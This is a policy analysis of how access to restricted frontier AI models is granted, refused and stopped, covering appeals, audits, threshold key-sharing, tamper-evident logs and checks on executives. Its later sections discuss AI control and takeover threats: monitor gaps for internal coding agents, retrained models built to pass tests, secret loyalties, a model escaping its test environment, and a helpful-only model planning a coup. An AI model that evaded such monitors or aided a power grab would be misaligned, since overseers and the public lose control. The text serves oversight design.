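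- *Reports to a legislature* let its members notice when a power has outgrown its purpose.
- *Court review* can stop a gatekeeper who ignores the law.
- *Expiry unless renewed* makes the gatekeeper argue for keeping a restriction, so that other people don't have to argue for ending it.

Auditors tend to neglect refusals. Admitting the wrong customer may lead to a hack and a scandal, but nobody hears about an engineer who gives up after being wrongly refused. A gatekeeper judged only on the applications it approves will therefore refuse too many people. An auditor could correct for this by removing the names from a sample of refused applications and asking different reviewers to decide them again.

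### What happened when users could appeal

The largest trial of these methods is in social media. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account has to tell the user why. The user can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to a certified outside body, without giving up the right to go to court.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. People who know they broke a rule are less likely to appeal, so 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions. Nearly all moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. A refused Mythos applicant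 would likewise be challenging a company's private rule.

The outside bodies disagree with the platforms even more often. They overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, takes cases free of charge. It overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

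| Outcome at Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and sided with the user | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and sided with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Never received the content, so decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users formally won 88% of these decisions, but in most of them nobody independent had seen the evidence. Users with suspended accounts, the closest parallel to people who lose access to a model, fared worst. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, because the platforms couldn't or wouldn't send the post that had led to the ban. It sided with the user in about a third of those it reviewed. Its rulings aren't binding, and it often doesn't learn whether the platform complied. Eder, Russo and colleagues looked at 2025 data from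 several such bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* and also found that platforms' participation and willingness to share information limited what the bodies could do.

An appeals body for AI access would face the same problem, since the company holds the whole file. It would need the power to demand that file, and some penalty for a company that didn't send it.

Outside review would also have to be faster than at Appeals Centre Europe, which took 65 days on average. Open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, so an applicant who won after 65 days would have lost more than half of the period in which access was most useful.

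### What the AI Act asks of officials

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates companies, but it also sets conditions for the officials who inspect them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can demand information from developers of general-purpose models. In each request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

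If the answers aren't enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if a model may pose risks across the EU, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to use independent experts and ask for access to source code, but the office has to give reasons. The letter that took Fable 5 offline would not have met this requirement, since Anthropic said it contained no specific details of the concern. The comparison is a little unfair because inspecting a model, which Article 92 covers, is less urgent than stopping one.

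Detailed rules have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), inspectors can ask for the weights and for every level of access the developer's own employees have. An inspector who saw only the public version could miss a helpful-only model that executives were using. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging the tests, so the company can't study what inspectors looked for. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any contract the expert had with a developer in the previous 12 months, and the developer being inspected can object to the choice.

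A developer facing a fine can see the evidence and gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. If a document contains another company's secrets, the Commission shows it in full only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has hired and named in advance, and they must not share its contents with the developer.

The technology industry wanted stronger confidentiality protection. In its *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026), the trade association CCIA Europe argued that only people who needed a document should see it, and that the draft gave the Commission too much discretion over redactions. This is a fair concern, but a developer can't respond to evidence if nobody on its side has read it.

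The Commission also has an emergency power to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the model threatens serious harm and the developer appears to have broken the AI Act. This power is nearly as drastic as the American order of June 2026. The main difference is that the Commission has to point to an apparent breach of a published law, and the EU's courts can review its decision. One weakness is that the provision sets no expiry date for such a measure.

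None of this helps refused users much. The AI Act's procedural rights in this area belong to model developers, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. A business that builds products on a model can complain that the developer broke the Act, and if the complaint starts a case, the Commission must hear the business before closing the case. The AI Office has also opened a general complaint tool. But the Act doesn't entitle anyone to use a restricted model, so a complaint that Anthropic misjudged the hospital engineer would probably fail.

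The AI Office will also struggle to use its powers fully. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Even a small unit has some leverage, because fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it would have trouble inspecting every important model in a year when one company released four in seven weeks.

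### What export law leaves out

American law generally requires agencies to invite comments on new regulations and briefly explain refusals, and it lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts the Commerce Department's export-control work from the chapter on court review and, with narrow exceptions, from the chapters that contain the agency duties.

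Because of this exemption, Anthropic could not ordinarily have challenged the June export order as arbitrary, whereas Judge Lin could find the supply chain label arbitrary in the Pentagon case. Anthropic could still have claimed that officials had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but such claims are usually harder to win.

The department does have its own appeal procedure. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by the bureau's action has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The under secretary must decide within a "reasonable time" and give written reasons, and that decision is final. The appellant can ask for a hearing, but the under secretary may refuse one. The original action stays in force unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it.

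An appeal would have gone to a senior official in the department that had sent the letter, with no deadline for an answer. A company that wanted Fable back quickly was therefore better off negotiating. A Spanish hospital that lost access might not have qualified to appeal, because the department addressed its order to Anthropic and could argue that the hospital was only indirectly affected.

The appeal procedure does not cover new regulations, so a Brazilian hospital group could contest the refusal of a chip licence but not the rule that made it need one. It also excludes the bureau's decisions on whether to remove a company from its main blacklist, the Entity List. If a case does reach a court, the government may show the judge classified evidence in private, without the other side present.

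Some of this is reasonable, because a judge can't bring back a chip that has left the country, and a public hearing might reveal how spies found a smuggler. The argument is weaker for a model that runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic could restore Fable while a judge considered the order, and switch it off again the same evening if the government won.

The president has to notify two congressional committees before changing the export regulations and give them the reasons. A letter to a single company doesn't change the regulations, so this duty presumably didn't cover the June order. Another section of the U.S. Code requires an unclassified report, which may have a classified annex. The White House could report on its choice of trusted partners in the same way.

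Export law also offers an example of a restriction that expired. In August 2022 the bureau issued a temporary denial order, which bars someone from dealing in American exports, for 180 days. It didn't seek a renewal, so the order lapsed in February 2023. Three years later the people named in the order appealed, asking the department to cancel it formally and correct the public record. In May 2026 the department dismissed the appeal because there was no order left to cancel, according to PolicyRisk's *Belgium Man Loses Long-Ended Export Ban Appeal*. The time limit ended the restriction without a lawsuit, but it also meant that nobody decided whether the restriction had been justified. An expiry rule for AI models would work better if a reviewer still examined the reasons for a restriction after it lapsed.

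### Three state laws

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. The first, California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office and report serious incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The law also protects employees who report dangers.

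The stated purpose of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is to create more transparency, a little of which could help a refused user. The report on each new model must list any generally applicable restrictions on its use and give people a way to contact the developer. But the developer doesn't have to explain or reconsider an individual refusal, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

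The public won't see everything that companies send to the state, either. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use from the state's public records law. Outsiders might have learned from those assessments about models that only a company's staff can use. Some secrecy is sensible because an incident report could describe an unrepaired flaw, though a summary could usually omit it.

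New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California gives developers 15 days to report such incidents.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a company's safety framework relies on vetting customers, an auditor might reasonably examine its vetting. But a safety auditor will mainly worry about people the company should have refused, which could make the company stricter with everyone.

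These duties in all three states are owed to the public or the government, and none gives a refused user a right to access, reasons or an appeal. California comes closest to widening access. Its SB 53 calls for a public computing cluster, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A cluster might help a university researcher run an open-weight model, but it won't give anyone access to Mythos.

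### Proposals to change the June order

By September 2026, companies were competing to become trusted partners of the White House without knowing how partners were chosen. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes the most detailed remedy. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres already hold classified contracts, have suitable staff and don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

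The federation would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A company that runs a regional power grid, for example, could then show that it does the kind of work the list is for. The test of hacking ability would stay classified.

This would be a clear improvement, and it needs no new law. But everyone involved would still answer to the same administration. The research centres depend on defence contracts, and NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter. They would probably catch a technical mistake, but they would find it harder to resist a president who wanted a rival's supporters off the list. An organisation that was refused access could cite the published criteria, but no independent body would hear its complaint.

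The Center for American Progress instead wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, on condition that officials disclose what they have done, courts can review it and Congress can overrule it. These conditions would apply whichever law officials relied on, so they could not avoid the new safeguards by continuing to use export controls. The centre names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

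AI companies have also asked for rules. Anthropic called for a statutory process in June, and OpenAI said it didn't believe the process it had gone through should become "the long-term default", as Stratfor reported. Neither company meets the same standard in its own vetting, since neither promises to give rejected applicants individual reasons or an independent appeal. A private company owes its customers less than a government owes its citizens, but the difference shrinks when two or three companies control the best tools for defending a hospital.

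Courts are unlikely to require these procedures. A writer at the legal forum Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system with no basis in statute. That may be right, but when a company agrees to a "voluntary" delay, there is no requirement for a judge to block. Congress would therefore have to create a right to review.

### Would published criteria help attackers?

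Anyone who knows the rules can try to meet them dishonestly. A criminal group that reads Anthropic's conditions for small testing firms learns that it needs a company at least a year old, two certified testers and some recent work.

A dishonest applicant that has read the criteria still has to spend a year and find two qualified people willing to risk their careers. Criteria like these remain useful after publication because they are hard to fake. The details worth hiding are those that are easy to evade, such as the signs that make a reviewer suspect a forged passport or the score at which the NSA considers a model dangerous. A gatekeeper can publish who qualifies and keep its detection methods secret, which is roughly what Anthropic already does.

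Giving reasons for a refusal is more difficult. If a company suspects that an applicant works for a foreign intelligence service, a letter saying so would warn the applicant and perhaps expose the source. The company could give ordinary reasons openly, such as missing proof of employment, and present sensitive evidence to an appeals body in a closed hearing. The EU's rule on named outside lawyers is a useful model because it lets someone on the applicant's side see the evidence and challenge it. It is much fairer than the American export rule, under which the judge may see classified evidence with nobody there to dispute it.

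A closed hearing still has a serious flaw. The applicant may be the only person who could explain a suspicious payment or a shared address, but the lawyer can't ask the applicant about it. The body could partly make up for this by giving the applicant a summary of the accusation that is specific enough to answer.

Outside reviewers also create a security risk, because someone could steal a model or a secret file from them. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators get only the access a task requires, for a limited time, under the same terms at every company. An appeals body usually wouldn't need access to the model, since most of its cases would depend on documents about the applicant.

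### Appeals that take too long

Slow appeals are a bigger practical problem, since a hospital under attack can't wait 65 days.

One answer is *provisional access*, meaning limited use of the tool during the appeal. The hospital engineer could use Claude Security to scan the hospital's own code, since that product returns flaws and fixes without letting her steer Mythos. If she lost the appeal, she would have gained little that an attacker would want. Provisional access makes less sense for Red Team or Specialized Access, where someone might develop an exploit in a few days and nobody could take the exploit back. A small panel that was always available could decide those appeals within days.

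The law also has to specify what happens if the gatekeeper misses a deadline. Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user if a platform sends nothing for 30 days, which is tolerable because a wrongly restored post usually does limited damage. If a missed deadline automatically gave applicants access to a hacking model, an attacker could flood the company with applications and wait. It would be safer to give the applicant the next lower tier of access, or to fine the company for each late decision.

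An emergency shutdown that lapses within days unless officials renew it would spare the company a long appeal. But officials might renew it every time, as governments often do with emergency powers, so each renewal should require new evidence and preferably a decision by someone else.

A regulator that followed every step of ordinary administrative law might never finish its rules for one AI model before the next came out. Congress could exempt it from those steps, as it exempted export officials, but most of the delay comes from public consultation on new rules. Writing a page of reasons takes an afternoon, so in an emergency a legislature could drop the consultation and still require written reasons and allow appeals.

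The cost of appeals is a weaker objection, because platforms handled 165 million of them, while AI companies vet perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of applicants for restricted models. Making appeals free and usable without a lawyer would keep them from becoming another advantage for large firms.

### Four gatekeepers on the same tests

The table applies the eight tests to company vetting, the White House partner list, American chip licensing and police face recognition. The tests apply differently to face recognition, because the person a decision can harm is usually someone the police scan rather than someone denied access. The face recognition column therefore shows whether anyone outside the police can check a decision to use the cameras, and it covers the EU's rules and London's separately.

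As written, the EU's police rules do best. A little-noticed provision of the AI Act requires national authorities to report each year the number of requests for live face recognition that judges or independent authorities decided, and the results. If none were refused, the public could find out and ask why. Neither the AI companies nor the White House publishes a comparable figure.

Chip licensing has the clearest criteria of the American systems but one of the weakest appeals processes. The partner list meets almost none of the standards for published criteria, reasons, appeals and outside review, and the need to keep the hacking threshold secret explains very little of that shortfall.

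| Test | Company vetting | White House partner list | Chip licensing | Police face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Partly: the final judgement is private | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasons | General reasons only | No | Yes, on appeal | EU: police justify each request to a judge or independent authority. London: to a senior officer |
| Deadline | Anthropic gives an estimate | No | None for deciding an appeal | EU: 24 hours to seek approval after an emergency start. London: none |
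| Independent appeal or approval | No | No | No: the under secretary decides | EU: yes. London: no |
| Audit of refusals | None known | None known | None known | EU: yearly figures. London: none known |
| Report to a legislature | No | None known | Yes | EU: public yearly report. London: no specific law requires one |
| Court review | Only under general law | The order creates no right to it | Mostly excluded | Yes |
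| Expiry unless renewed | No, but applicants can reapply | No | Only for some orders | Yes: each use needs new approval |

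## Dividing control among several holders

Published criteria and appeals restrain a gatekeeper who follows the rules, but one who ignores them can still grant or cut off access within hours, long before an appeals body or a court can respond. Control shared by several people is harder to abuse because none of them can use it alone, even if they are willing to break the rules.

### Keys that need several people

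The usual arrangement is a *threshold rule*, in which *n* people each hold part of the control and any *m* of them can use it together. Under a three-of-five rule, any three of the five holders can approve a request, but two can't.

The holders could simply vote, but whoever runs the computer could ignore the result. A method called *secret sharing*, which dates from 1979, makes the rule much harder to ignore by splitting a cryptographic key:

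1. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random curve that has the value 7 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*².
2. It gives each holder one point on the curve: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Then it deletes the curve and the key.
3. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so three holders can reconstruct it and read off the 7. Endless curves pass through two points, so two holders can't tell which is right.

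Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the key. The key is vulnerable when the holders reassemble it, because whoever runs the computer they use could copy it. To avoid this, designers can keep the key in a sealed device that works only when enough holders present their cards.

### What the numbers show

Suppose someone has a 10% chance of capturing any given holder, by bribery or threats for example, and that capturing one doesn't make it easier to capture another. A single holder would lose control 10% of the time. Under a three-of-five rule, the attacker needs at least three holders:

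10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four holders out of five. The risk is 0.86%, about a twelfth of the risk with one holder.

A higher threshold reduces this risk further but makes decisions easier to block, because any *n* − *m* + 1 holders can do so by refusing to take part.

| Keys needed | Chance that captured holders can act | Chance that captured holders can block |
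|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

An honest mistake can also block a decision. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its online election because one of three trustees had lost his key, and all three keys were needed to decrypt the result. heise's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers apparently worried much more about collusion than about locking themselves out. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that they planned to rerun the election with a rule requiring only two of the three keys. If each trustee had a 5% chance of losing a key, the old rule would fail 14% of the time and the new one less than 1%. But the new rule would also let any two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant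 to prevent.

### Why independence matters more than number

The 0.86% assumes that an attacker has to capture each holder separately. Suppose instead that one authority has a 5% chance of capturing all five at once, perhaps because it employs them all. The three-of-five risk then becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

The risk of capture is then 5.8%, nearly seven times as high. Adding four more holders under the same authority and requiring five of nine would reduce it only to 5.1%. Halving the authority's chance of capturing everyone would reduce it to 3.3% without adding any holders. Nobody knows the true probabilities for an AI company, but a shared weakness will account for most of the risk unless it is very unlikely.

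Five managers at one company are a poor choice of holders because the chief executive can dismiss all of them. Five federal agencies have the same problem with the president. A better group might include the developer, an outside evaluator, a retired judge, a hospital association and another country's safety institute. Whoever appoints the holders could still choose allies, and might sincerely see this as a precaution against the other side.

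Financial ties can also make holders less independent of each other. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation had no settled funding system. An evaluator that builds a large business around one developer could lose much of that business by publishing a damning report, even if it owns no shares in the developer.

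### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The internet's domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use, has used divided control since 2010. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged the system's answers, and the chain of signatures starts with a single *root key*. Someone who stole this key could make forged answers look genuine.

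ICANN, the American nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through an affiliate. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate it. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root. The key is kept at two sites, each with its own seven officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists officers from seven different countries at each site, including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe at one, so no government could gain control of three officers at a site just by pressuring its own citizens.

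The officers meet at a secure site for a *key ceremony*. Each has the physical key to a safe deposit box that contains credentials for a sealed device. The device is never connected to a network and can destroy the root key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Three officers insert their credentials in turn, and the device signs the next set of keys. The published policy gives the PIN for every smartcard as 11223344, so the protection comes from controlling who can reach the cards. IANA also publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs of the ceremonies, according to its *DNSSEC Information*.

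If every device fails, rebuilding the root key from a backup can require five of seven other people, who hold shares of the key that protects the backup. Signing happens regularly, so a low threshold keeps it from stalling. Rebuilding is rare and could put the root key on new equipment, so its threshold should be higher. If an attacker had a 10% chance of capturing each person, they would capture enough people to sign 2.6% of the time but enough to rebuild only 0.02% of the time. To sign, three corrupt officers would still need to get into a site that the operator guards.

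The operator can get around the three-of-seven rule. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days and must expire within 180 days of being made, so the internet would run out of valid signatures if the officers stayed away for too long. In that case, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the safe deposit boxes if they film it and record signed statements. If they can't reach either site, they can create a temporary key elsewhere. The operator would find it hard to bypass the rule secretly, since the officers would find the drilled boxes at the next ceremony.

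Verisign recalls that the pandemic caused one such interruption, disrupting the in-person ceremonies and a plan to replace the key every three years. The replacement finally took place on 11 October 2026. ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned but that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

Dividing control among several holders suits rare decisions with serious consequences, such as giving someone a helpful-only model or turning off a model's logging. It could also apply to the power to withhold updates from FlexHEG chips. It doesn't suit routine requests, since an AI company couldn't hold a ceremony for every hospital that wants to scan its own code.

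### Granting, refusing and stopping

People disagree about how many holders it should take to stop an AI system. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point to rocket launches, where controllers ask every station and a single "no-go" holds the launch. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that throttling chips remotely or revoking their licences should require authorisation from several parties, and that the rules should expire unless those parties renew them.

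Both can be right, because a held launch takes nothing away from anyone, while a chip that stops working may be running a hospital. The appropriate threshold depends on who suffers from a mistake and whether anyone can undo it. For five holders, one possible set of rules is:

| Decision | Holders needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Admit an applicant to a low tier | One | The capability is limited, and the company can withdraw it |
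| Refuse that applicant | Two | One careless or biased reviewer can't shut someone out |
| Open a helpful-only model | Four | Nobody can take back what a user has learned from it |
| Stop a model in an emergency | One, for 72 hours | There may be no time to find the others |
| Keep it stopped | Three, with regular renewal | One holder can't use a shutdown as a bargaining tool |

Refusals need their own threshold. If admission required approval from three of five holders, three who never read the hospital engineer's application would in effect have refused her.

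Letting one holder order an emergency stop keeps it fast, and having the stop lapse after 72 hours unless two others confirm it limits abuse. OpenAI can halt a research job within 35 seconds of an order, but collecting three signatures first would delay the order. There is a 41% chance that a captured holder can interrupt the service, but only a 0.86% chance that captured holders can prolong the interruption on their own. The rules would also have to prevent a holder from ordering a new stop every 72 hours, for instance by requiring a second signature after any stop that the others didn't confirm.

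Automatic restart makes sense for a model that customers depend on, but not for a research model that has broken out of its test environment. If the other holders can't be reached, perhaps because of something the research model did, that model should stay off until three of them approve a restart.

Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. They want independent observers to watch the tests, and they would judge a company more by how many decisions it changes after a challenge than by how often it stops something.

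### Checks on executives

AI companies already use a simple form of divided control. Anthropic, for example, requires two people to authorise access to its model weights. But according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Anthropic claims in its reports on internal security to be protected only against unsophisticated insiders and outsiders short of a nation state. A chief executive who understands the system and can promote or dismiss both of the people who authorise access is harder to guard against.

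Monitoring can have a similar gap. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents looks for behaviour that departs from the user's intent or breaks the company's security and compliance rules (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). An agent that faithfully helped an executive with a bad plan would pass the check on intent, so only the check against the company's own rules could flag it.

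Davidson and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses a helpful-only model, including the most senior executive, do so through a channel that logs and monitors every request, or get permission from several people. Companies could also avoid keeping such models by training one for a particular safety test and deleting it afterwards.

This is hard to enforce because researchers retrain models constantly, and almost any retraining could remove a model's refusals. Davidson and colleagues suggest monitoring all retraining or testing models afterwards, but admit that someone might train a model to pass the test. They also recommend assigning the stages of training to different teams and having an internal team try to get unauthorised access. Companies may resist keeping detailed logs because a court could demand them as evidence.

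AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators more access. In October 2026 Anthropic started giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had already given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within its corporate structure, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

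Evaluators' level of access matters because some of the most serious misuse could occur long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does such evaluations, but the example supports it. But evaluators with employee-level access can only observe and warn, and none of these arrangements is known to give an outsider a share of control.

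### Logs that show tampering

An executive who controls the computers might use a helpful-only model and then delete the record. A *tamper-evident log* makes this detectable. It relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters the file:

1. The software records each use of the model, including who used it and when.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the new entry together with the previous fingerprint, which links every entry to all the earlier ones.
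3. Every few minutes it sends the latest fingerprint to several outside parties.

If the executive later deletes Tuesday's entry and recalculates the chain, every fingerprint from Tuesday onward changes and no longer matches the outsiders' copies, which the executive can't alter. The outsiders should also compare their copies with one another, in case the company sent them different versions. The company can share a well-designed fingerprint without revealing anything about what the entries contain.

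Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar check for models. The company would store a fingerprint of the weights in several safe places immediately after training, and a later check would show whether anyone had changed them. The check wouldn't reveal a flaw that someone had introduced during training.

Logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms was turned off for almost a year. Even a perfect chain of fingerprints would have shown nothing wrong, because it covers only what the log recorded. One remedy is to have the model's servers answer a request only after confirming that the log has saved it, and to require several keys to turn that rule off.

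Somebody also has to read the log. The police officer in Alpharetta carried on after 84 searches had been logged. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor read the full records of important decisions and that the public get a summary. The contents of a record could be kept secret, but its existence would always be disclosed, so outsiders would at least know what to ask for.

### Several suppliers, and AI that refuses its operators

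A government that buys all its military AI from one company depends on that company's honesty. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend buying from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems wouldn't extend to the whole army. They warn that this fails if all the suppliers build their products with the same company's AI, because the products could then share the same weakness.

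Davidson and colleagues would also limit what AI does for the people who run it. Developers would train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around the company's security or build a secret loyalty into a model. If someone asked for help with a coup, the system would alert several independent parties. They suggest requiring several officers to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders. More tentatively, they propose that such weapons never fire on their own country's citizens.

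With these limits, a model could refuse at the moment someone asks for help, which human keyholders can't do. But the law is often unclear in a political crisis, when each side claims to be the legitimate government. Many steps towards a coup also look like ordinary lobbying or security work. Davidson and colleagues propose that reviewers look for patterns across many conversations and consider the user's role and duties. A helpful-only model wouldn't refuse at all, so these limits still depend on controlling who can use such a model.

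### Can a determined leader remove the checks?

A leader determined to gain power could try to dismiss the holders and evaluators and retrain the model. Davidson and colleagues accept that this is a real risk, but reply that some checks can't be removed without another party's consent, and that removing others would alarm people powerful enough to resist. It is also harder to find an excuse for removing checks that barely slow researchers down.

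Their best reply rests on their view that the people most likely to attempt a coup are opportunists. A leader might ask a helpful-only model how to achieve an ordinary political goal, learn that the surest way is to seize power, and receive a plan for doing so deniably. Without that conversation, the leader might never attempt a coup. Modest obstacles could therefore prevent many coups, even if they wouldn't stop someone who had already decided on one.

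The reply about consent looks weaker after the events of 2026. Davidson and colleagues point out that a government can't alter a supplier's terms of service on its own, and they consider contracts an especially promising way to divide power. But a government can still switch suppliers. When Anthropic kept two limits on military use, the Pentagon dropped the company, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours. Having several suppliers protects against secret loyalties, but it also makes switching easier. The limits would be much harder to escape if every supplier insisted on them or a law required them.

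Five keyholders will not stop a head of state who already controls the army and the courts. But that leader would have to remove the keyholders openly, which would give everyone else some warning.

### Does sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

Each additional party that holds a copy of a powerful model gives thieves another chance to steal it. If five parties each had a full copy and a 2% chance of losing it to a thief, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10%. If they instead each held one share of a key to a single copy, and any three shares could unlock it, a thief who had to steal the shares one by one would succeed less than 0.01% of the time. Sharing control of a single, well-guarded copy is therefore much safer than giving each party its own.

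Davidson and colleagues want the other parties to have the model's help as well as a share in decisions. When strategic advice is too risky to publish, they would still share it with the company's employees and board, its auditors, every political party and foreign governments. They would give employees and auditors access to AI research capabilities, since they could otherwise miss a secret loyalty that only the best AI could detect. The defenders who get hacking capabilities first would work under several overseers, so that nobody could find a vulnerability and keep it for later use. AI company executives would not be among these defenders.

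These parties could use the model on the developer's servers, with monitoring, so nobody would need another copy. But an opposition party that relied on this access could lose it just when a crisis began. Cutting off any of these parties should therefore also require several keys, with the developer holding only one.
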